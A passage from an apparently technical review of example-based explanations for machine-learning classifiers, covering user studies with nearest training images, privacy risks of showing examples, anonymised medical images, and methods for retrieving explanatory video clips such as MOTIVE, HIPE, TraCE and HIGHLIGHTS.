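| Confidence and most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three nearest images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Examples gave the best result on ImageNet, where their lead over Grad-CAM and the prominent-object heatmap was statistically significant. Grad-CAM did hardly better than a heatmap unrelated to the network's decision, so its information about the network seems to have helped little with this task. Examples scored higher than extremal perturbation, the only masking method compared, by 2.2 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on dogs.

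On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with examples than with the confidence score alone. A third of the photographs were adversarial, and the network had mislabelled all of them. For adversarial photographs of dogs, the nearest images from the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the dog shown, which led people to accept the wrong label. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only natural photographs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in the dataset, examples gave the best accuracy on dogs, 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. Examples can therefore help even with unfamiliar breeds, but not when someone has deliberately fooled the network.

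Before each question, every group also saw a definition of the label and three training images that the network had confidently assigned to that class. The study therefore measured what the nearest examples add to ordinary ones, and the benefit over having no examples may be larger. A small test with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. The six who used nearest images scored 76.67%, and the five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.00%.

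The task was to check the label, though, and a picture dictionary can help with that. If a photograph shows a bee-eater and the network answers "lorikeet", three pictures of lorikeets make the mistake obvious, even if they don't explain why the network made it. So better judgement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts using two nearest examples, a LIME heatmap or a heatmap that highlighted words at random. All three reliably improved people's decisions, even though the random heatmap contained no information about the model.

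### When examples excuse an error

Examples can also make people more lenient about a model's errors. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people, who rated a network's labels for handwritten digits from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly right). Some saw the three nearest training digits from a twin system, and the others saw three unrelated digits. When the network was wrong, the nearest digits raised the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They had no reliable effect on ratings of correct labels or on trust in the system. Trust depended on how many errors people saw.

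*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) also found that people became more lenient about errors but still recognised them as errors. Some leniency is reasonable, because examples such as the zeros that looked like sixes make an error easier to understand. That helps someone repairing the model but could be a drawback for someone who has to catch its mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples can lead people to rely on wrong predictions, the more serious effect that Dodge had pointed out.

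### The knowledge an example demands

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes similar and typical examples among twelve forms of explanation that people can understand without technical knowledge of AI. Viewers still need to understand what the examples show.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with 96 English speakers. The participants judged a network's labels for ordinary digits and for numerals in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Each label came with the three nearest training images. Participants identified 77% of the network's errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada numerals. Yet they rated the examples shown with Kannada errors as more helpful, at an average of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for errors on ordinary digits. People can evidently find examples helpful while missing most of the errors. Every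 participant saw examples, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without them.

Choosing different examples helped a little. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) reports a controlled study with 98 people that replaced the nearest Kannada numerals with ones typical of the predicted class. A numeral the network had misread then stood out more clearly from its examples. The proportion of correct judgements rose from 0.65 to 0.70, and the average time per item fell from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds. People did not rate the new examples as more helpful, and their trust in the system did not change significantly.

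This improvement relied on masking. The method ran LIME on 1,000 training images per class, with 500 altered copies of each, to find the characteristic parts of each numeral. It then tested those parts by neutralising them and measuring the change in the network's confidence. As in some of the systems from the 2000s, people saw real images that a program had selected with the help of altered ones. The formula that ranks the training images also compares each one with the typical image of the class, never with the query. Every query with the same label would therefore get the same three examples unless an earlier search narrows the candidates. Those examples would be useful for learning to read the numeral, but they wouldn't be a local explanation.

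People can understand every detail of an example without knowing how much each difference matters. Zhang, Ren and colleagues studied this with house prices in *Comparables XAI* (2026). Property valuers often start from the price of a similar house and adjust it. Suppose the similar house is worth $500,000, and the house being valued is 500 square feet larger but three miles farther from the centre. If each extra square foot adds $20 and each extra mile subtracts $5,000, the adjusted price is $500,000 + $10,000 − $15,000 = $495,000.

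Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed rates with the model's own behaviour. Their method leaves the query house unchanged and alters the similar house in small steps until it matches the query, showing how the model's estimate changes along the way. In their user studies, people made more accurate estimates with these steps than with unadjusted examples. But most of the intermediate houses don't exist, so the model has to run on invented inputs.

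### Whose data the viewer sees

Showing a real example can also expose private data, such as somebody's chest X-ray. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between explanation and privacy. It describes influence functions that display training data as a direct breach of privacy. Unusual people are at greater risk, because unusual examples tend to have more influence. If the class outliers that Nematov's group found in so many explanations were patients, showing them would be a privacy problem. An attacker can also collect the examples returned for many queries, and one demonstration recovered entire training sets this way.

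Perturbation-based methods reveal less about who was in the training data. Allana and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of off-distribution inputs, which can also make the explanations less faithful. So the inputs that count against masking in the 2019 argument also help protect the privacy of people in the training data.

Researchers in medical imaging have tried to keep the examples while removing the patients' identities. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) says that each example image must be understandable to people, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the signs of disease that make it relevant to the query. Blurring a whole image may protect the patient's privacy but can also destroy those signs.

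In *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) trained a network to split an image into three lists of numbers, one each for the signs of disease, the patient's identity and everything else. During training, they replaced one list with the corresponding list from another patient and penalised any change in the other two. To anonymise an image, a second network invents an identity that should not match any patient in the data, and the first network redraws the image with that identity.

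On chest X-rays, a recognition network matched 77.24% of the original images to the right patient but only 10.63% of the anonymised ones. It wrongly matched images of different patients 13.95% of the time, so by this test an anonymised image was no more likely to be matched to its original patient than to a stranger. A second network recognised fluid around the lungs with 78.41% accuracy on the anonymised images, down from 81.73% on the originals. Networks made all these measurements, so the results don't show whether a doctor would find the images convincing.

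*Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) uses a diffusion model to generate chest X-rays that explain the decisions of a classifier trained in a setting that restricts access to the full collection of images. It notes that the generated images must not be too similar to the real ones, or they could still compromise a patient's privacy.

Neither kind of image can still count as a natural or an influential example. Before presenting a redrawn image as a similar example, someone would have to run the classifier on it and check that its embedding is still close to the query's. Redrawing may also remove the feature that mattered to the classifier's decision. In Montenegro and Cardoso's chest X-rays, a new identity changed the shape of the torso. If a classifier had wrongly learned to diagnose disease from torso shape, the anonymised image might lack the evidence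 of that error contained in the original training image.

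## Explaining video decisions with video clips

Hiley and colleagues liked examples in video because a training clip plays on the same screen as the query clip and needs no special display. But a program first has to pick that clip out of perhaps 300,000 others. In their 2019 passage, they mention how much computation this takes, but not whether video makes the choice itself harder.

### Finding the right clip

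Two years later, case-based reasoning on video was still an open challenge. Systems that decide by comparing a new case with stored ones already worked on tables, photographs and text, but there was no good general way to compare videos efficiently and find similar ones. The 2019 claim is consistent with this because it is only about showing a clip once a program has found it. An explanation requires both finding a suitable clip and showing it, and a clip can be easy to watch even if it was badly chosen.

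Finding similar video clips is difficult partly because of their size. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames per second and 224 by 224 pixels contain about 38 million numbers, 250 times as many as a single photograph of that size. Embeddings shrink this to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers per clip, which a computer can search quickly. A harder problem is deciding whether two clips count as similar when the same thing happens at different times in each.

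Suppose the height of a hand over the seven frames of a clip is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. In a second clip, the hand makes the same movement two frames later: 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. In a third, it stays still at a height of 1. Adding up the squared frame-by-frame differences from the first clip gives 10 for the second clip and 5 for the third, so the motionless hand counts as the better match.

An embedding of the whole clip reduces this problem, because many networks average over time near the output, and the average hardly depends on when the hand goes up. But the average also mixes everything in the clip. If a cook chops for two seconds and spends the other eight at the fridge, the nearest training clips may show people at fridges. Searching among short segments would help, but then someone has to choose which segment of the query to explain.

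A clip of someone chopping onions in a kitchen can match other clips in appearance or in movement. A clip of someone rinsing a knife in the same kitchen shares its scenery, while a clip of someone chopping onions at a campsite shares its movement. If the network relied on the kitchen, the knife clip is the more faithful match, even if it looks odd. Someone who wants to know where the network learned the movement needs the campsite clip. An ordinary similarity score doesn't separate these two kinds of match.

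### Tracing movement to training clips

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, January 2026) introduces MOTIVE, a method that looks for the training clips behind the movement in generated videos. The models it explains produce video from a written description, so it doesn't explain a label such as "chopping onions". It is still useful here because it addresses the confusion of motion with appearance directly, by trying to separate the two.

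The models are diffusion models. During training, a program compresses a clip into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise or a closely related quantity. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all frames and grid positions.

MOTIVE compares the query video with each training clip by the cosine of their gradients, the similarity measure that did best in Hanawa's tests. Unlike an influence function, this score doesn't use the inverse Hessian. MOTIVE adds the same noise at the same strength to every clip, so chance differences in the noise don't affect the ranking.

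Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The gradient for the smaller of the two main models has about 1.4 billion entries, and a random projection compresses it to 512. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking from full gradients, and using 2,048 entries raised this only to 0.76. Wu and colleagues also use a single noise strength, which gave a correlation of 0.66 with an average over ten strengths. These correlations may be high enough for choosing a thousand clips out of ten thousand. They are less likely to be high enough for an explanation that shows only the top three, because a modest change in the ranking could replace all of them.

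#### Correcting for length

Longer clips tend to produce larger gradients. Without a correction, the correlation between a clip's score and its length was 0.78, so the top-ranked clips were mostly long ones. For a query about floating, the top clips had no visible theme before the correction and showed waves, surfing and floating objects after it.

Wu and colleagues describe the correction as dividing each gradient by the number of frames. On its own, this can't change the final score, because cosine similarity ignores a gradient's magnitude. The effective correction must be their other one, converting every clip to 81 frames at 16 frames per second, or about five seconds. This reduced the correlation with clip length by 54%.

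#### Weighting the loss by movement

Scores for whole clips also favour shared backgrounds and objects. MOTIVE counters this with a motion mask, in four steps:

1. A tracking program estimates how far each pixel moves from frame to frame.
2. MOTIVE rescales these distances so that the smallest in the clip becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
3. It shrinks the result to fit the compressed grid and multiplies the squared error at each position by the weight there.
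4. It averages the weighted errors, computes the gradient of this new loss, and compares gradients as before.

An invented example with three-number gradients shows the effect. The first number reflects the query's kitchen, the second a different kitchen, and the third the movement. The query's gradient is (3, 0, 1). Clip A has the same kitchen but the opposite movement, so its gradient is (3, 0, −1). Clip B has the other kitchen but the same movement, so its gradient is (0, 3, 1). The cosine with the query is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks as more similar because it shares the query's kitchen. If the mask removes the contribution of everything stationary, only the third number is left, and A scores −1 while B scores 1.

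The network processes the whole picture, including the background, and the mask only weights the network's errors afterwards, so it doesn't alter the clip. MOTIVE does add noise, so premise 3, that example methods run the model only on real inputs, isn't literally true of it. But the network learned from clips with this kind of noise, so the reason behind the premise still holds.

However, the separation is incomplete, because the mask keeps a moving hand's colour and shape as well as its path. The network may also use the still background to predict what happens at the hand. Because the weights depend on the largest movement in each clip, a curtain that stirs slightly in an otherwise still room gets a weight of 1. Wu and colleagues reduce the weight of clips in which only the camera moves, since the whole picture then seems to move. They also warn that static footage can dilute a short informative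 stretch when a clip is scored as a whole.

Applying the mask to a classifier would require a further change. A video generator has a separate error at each position in each frame, which the mask can weight, but a classifier's loss on the onion clip is a single number for the whole clip. A designer could instead try weighting the network's internal embeddings before the network averages them, but the results for MOTIVE don't show whether that would work.

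### What better generated videos show

Wu and colleagues tested MOTIVE by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They chose 50 query videos covering ten kinds of motion, such as rolling and bouncing, and gave a training clip a vote each time it was among the highest-scoring clips for a query. They then fine-tuned the generators on the 10% of clips with the most votes. The table gives the dynamic degree, a benchmark's percentage score for how much movement the generated videos contain.

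| Clips used for fine-tuning | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| All | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| A random tenth | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| The tenth with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| The tenth chosen without the mask | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| The tenth chosen with the mask | 47.6 | 48.3 |

The mask added about four points to both models. The top tenth of clips contained only 4.3% more movement on average than the bottom tenth, so the mask didn't simply select the liveliest clips. Another benchmark score, for smoothness of motion, hardly changed. When 17 people compared pairs of videos for motion quality, they preferred the version with the mask in 46.9% of comparisons and the version without it in 33.1%, with 20.0% ties. People therefore noticed some benefit from the mask, but less than the 74.1% preference over the original model might suggest.

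These evaluations all test the selection of data. The 17 people watched generated videos and judged how well things moved. They did not watch the training clips or use them to work out why a generator had produced a particular movement. A better generator is evidence that the thousand or so selected clips are, as a group, good training data for movement, but it doesn't show whether the top three would make sense to a viewer as an explanation of one video.

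The voting also favours clips that are useful for many queries, whereas a local explanation should favour clips that matter for one. Even before the votes, the 100 most influential clips for bouncing and for floating overlapped by about 45%, compared with 13% for free fall and stretching. Bouncing and floating may really draw on the same footage, as Wu and colleagues think. But class outliers cause similar repetition in image explanations, and overlap figures can't distinguish between these causes.

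### Models that store pieces of video

Prototype models, which decide by comparing the input with stored pieces of training data, also exist for video. An early example, the dynamic prototype network (DPNet, 2021), detects deepfakes. Its prototypes are short moving patches from real and faked videos, and a viewer can watch the patch that the new video resembles. *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition* (Gulshad, Long and van Noord, 2023) describes DPNet as finding unnatural movements and artefacts that appear over time.

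Video examples probably have their clearest advantage in this kind of task. If a face flickers between frames, each frame may look normal. A heatmap could mark the cheek, but a viewer would have to guess what was wrong with it, while a stored patch with the same flicker shows the fault. Gulshad and colleagues point out that DPNet also has an easier task than most video models because it chooses between only two labels.

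The HIPE model recognises human actions and explains each decision at three levels. For the label "playing daf", it shows one prototype for the daf, one for percussion and one for musical instruments in general. Someone who has never heard of a daf can still see that the network recognised a kind of drum.

HIPE matches regions of a clip with prototypes, much as ProtoPNet does for images, but each prototype covers a small area of a training video over several frames. It then places the clip and all the labels in a hyperbolic space, which suits branching hierarchies because it has much more room towards its edge than an ordinary space. Training draws each clip towards its label in this space.

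The broader prototypes can be puzzling. For "applying eye makeup", HIPE shows an eye for the action itself, hair for the group "self grooming" and a hand for the group "human object interaction". Each prototype needs a label giving its level, because a viewer could otherwise mistake the hair for direct evidence of eye makeup.

Gulshad and colleagues argue that HIPE is faithful because it loses little accuracy compared with models that don't explain themselves. Accuracy is a reason to use the model, but it doesn't show that two patches match for the reason a viewer would assume, as Hoffmann demonstrated with compressed bird photographs. HIPE also has to mark the matching region by stretching a coarse similarity map over the frames, so the region's timing is as uncertain as in a heatmap from a late layer.

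### Showing which movement the clips share

If three example clips all contain a kick, a rolling ball and a running defender, the viewer can't tell which of these movements explains the model's decision. In *TraCE*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in heatmaps, because marking a footballer and the ball doesn't show whether the swing of the leg or the path of the ball mattered.

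TraCE is a concept bottleneck model, which means it first scores a list of understandable concepts and then computes the label from those scores. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) note in *Concepts in Motion* that such models are hard to extend to video because the concepts are difficult to extract and follow over time. TraCE gets its motion concepts by tracing moving points through the training videos and grouping paths of similar shape. One group might contain short downward strokes. These concepts have no names, so the display shows each one by drawing typical paths over clips in which it is strong. Separate concepts cover objects and scenes.

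Participants in two studies of action recognition preferred TraCE in at least 93% of comparisons with a method that describes movement in words and with an earlier method, by some of the same researchers, that follows a single person's joints. They preferred it to a heatmap-based concept model about 78% of the time. They also rated how well each concept matched the movement shared by its four strongest clips. TraCE's traced paths averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the joints and 2.2 for the words. This suggests that drawing the shared movement makes a set of clips much easier to interpret than describing it in words.

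In a further study, 50 people compared explanations for answers to questions about videos. The study used only cases where both models gave the same correct answer, so participants couldn't favour an explanation because its answer was right. They preferred TraCE to explanations in words in 70.4% of comparisons, and to those based on joints in 85.6%.

These are preferences and ratings, and participants didn't have to predict the model's behaviour or catch its mistakes. Switching concepts off gave evidence that they matter to the model. On clips whose labels specify a direction, removing the concepts for the correct direction lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, while removing an equal number for the opposite direction raised it by about one percentage point. In another test, the model labelled a clip of somebody pushing a bottle from right to left as "opening bottle", and switching off the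 object concept "bottle cap" corrected the answer. These tests left the video unchanged but removed some of the model's internal values.

The four clips in the rating study were the strongest examples of a concept, chosen without regard to any query. They explain what the concept means, and the concept then explains the decision. The display also draws lines over the footage, positioned using Grad-CAM, to show the viewer what to look for. It therefore loses part of the advantage claimed in 2019, that an explanation can be shown without any processing.

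### Clips of game-playing agents

More direct evidence about choosing clips comes from programs that play video games, called agents. Researchers have tested whether short clips of an agent's own behaviour help people understand how it plays. These clips are global explanations, but their viewers also have to learn about a model from a few seconds of video.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments at which the agent's action matters most. Their method uses Q-values, the agent's estimates of the total future reward for each action it could take. The importance of a situation s is the gap between its best and worst action a:

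I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man meets a ghost, and the Q-values are 500 for turning back and 20 for going on. The importance is the difference, 480. In an empty corridor, with Q-values of 510 and 490, it is 20. The program keeps the five most important moments from 50 simulated games, spaced far enough apart that their clips don't overlap. Each clip lasts 40 steps, with 10 after the important moment and most of the rest before it. Amir and Amir include this context because a viewer would learn very little from a single second of video of a self-driving car, for example.

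Participants watched clips of agents of different ability and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or the first clips of a game, and also found its clips more helpful. A variant that avoids showing similar situations did better still. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the set, and replaces that one only if the new moment is more important. Near-duplicates are therefore a problem for viewers of these clips, as they are for people who receive retrieved training examples.

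Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, compared the effects of selecting clips and adding heatmaps. Participants saw either random Pac-Man clips or clips chosen by the version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours variety, with or without heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. They picked the better of two agents and described an agent's strategy. Those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied. Heatmaps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people see what information an agent relied on.

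So careful selection helped more than marking the frames did. This supports using clips, but it also confirms that finding good ones is the hard part, since random clips were just as easy to display. The result doesn't show that retrieved training clips would beat heatmaps for a video classifier, because Huber and colleagues had no group that saw heatmaps without clips, and a classifier has no Q-values to calculate importance from.

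### Preparing clips for a viewer

Video clips take longer to view than photographs. If the query and three training clips last ten seconds each, a person needs 40 seconds to watch them one after another, compared with a few seconds for four photographs. Checking a hundred decisions this way takes more than an hour. Playing the clips side by side takes less time, but people may miss a small movement in one while they watch another. A heatmap over the query adds no footage, although people may want to replay the clip.

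Viewers have limited time, so adding information to an explanation can mean leaving something else out. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gave one group of participants graphs that split an agent's expected reward into its sources. Because the graphs took a while to interpret, it did not show that group the videos, so those participants lacked the context around each situation. A designer who adds heatmaps, distances and labels to every clip may also have to leave something out.

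The obvious remedy is to trim the clips, preferably before the search. A program that cuts them into short segments and then compares those segments shows the viewer exactly the footage it matched. If it instead compares ten-second clips and shows only two seconds of each, the viewer may never see what made them similar. Judging by the HIGHLIGHTS clips, it may also help to keep some of the lead-up to the important moment.

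Clips are easier to compare when they are aligned, so a video player could time them so that the knife reaches the board at the same moment in each. Shifting the starting point is safer than stretching a slow clip to match a fast one, because the network may have used speed to tell chopping from slicing.

The viewer should also be able to see the frames that the model received. A model that takes 8 frames from a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second gets about 3% of them. Somebody who watches the full clip might attribute the model's decision to a flick of the wrist that fell between two of those frames. The display could play the sampled frames as a short slideshow next to the normal video, for both the query and the training clips. This matters less for photographs, because the viewer and the model usually receive nearly the same picture. For video, the claim that people can view an example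 just as they view the model's input needs qualifying, because they normally watch the source video, while the input may be eight stills.

Similar clips are more informative when shown beside a contrasting one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) makes this point about game-playing agents. Separate highlights can make two agents of very different ability look alike if both happen to act the same way at the important moments, so it is better to show situations where they disagree. For a classifier, the designer could pair a clip labelled "closing a cupboard" with a real clip of somebody opening a similar one, to check whether the scenery alone explains the label. Playing the query backwards would give a closer match, but it would alter the input.

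Including a contrasting clip may also make people less credulous. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study with more than 1,500 participants in which people were more likely to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one, when it came with an explanation. Three clips whose labels all match the model's decision could easily have this effect. A fourth, similar clip with a different label gives the viewer a reason to hesitate, although none of the studies above tested this with a video classifier.

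### Cost and real-time use

Hiley and colleagues also wanted explanations light enough to run close to real time, with surveillance as their example. Whether clips are fast enough depends on how a program chooses them. It can find similar clips quickly because it can store all the training embeddings in advance. With 512 numbers per clip and four bytes per number, the embeddings for 300,000 clips take up about 600 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can search them in well under a second.

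Computing influence takes much longer. MOTIVE needed about 150 hours on one graphics processor to compute the gradients for 10,000 training clips, or 2.3 hours on 64 processors. This happens only once, but 300,000 clips would take 4,500 hours on one processor at the same rate. Each new query then took about 54 seconds, nearly all of it to compute the query's gradient, and comparing it with the 10,000 stored gradients took 46 milliseconds. A typical classifier is smaller than these generators and should need less time.

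*Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the computation for this kind of attribution by a factor of two to three. Its method prepares each clip once, reuses it with several draws of noise, and chooses the noise strengths more efficiently. At best, that would bring a 54-second query down to about 18 seconds. More exact methods are far slower. MAGIC, for example, needs several times the computation of the original training run for every query.

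A program can find similar clips almost immediately, but they may have had no effect on the decision. Influential clips take too long to compute for live use. A surveillance system could therefore show similar clips at once and compute influential ones later for the decisions that someone wants to investigate. The person at the screen still needs half a minute to watch three ten-second clips, while the camera keeps recording.
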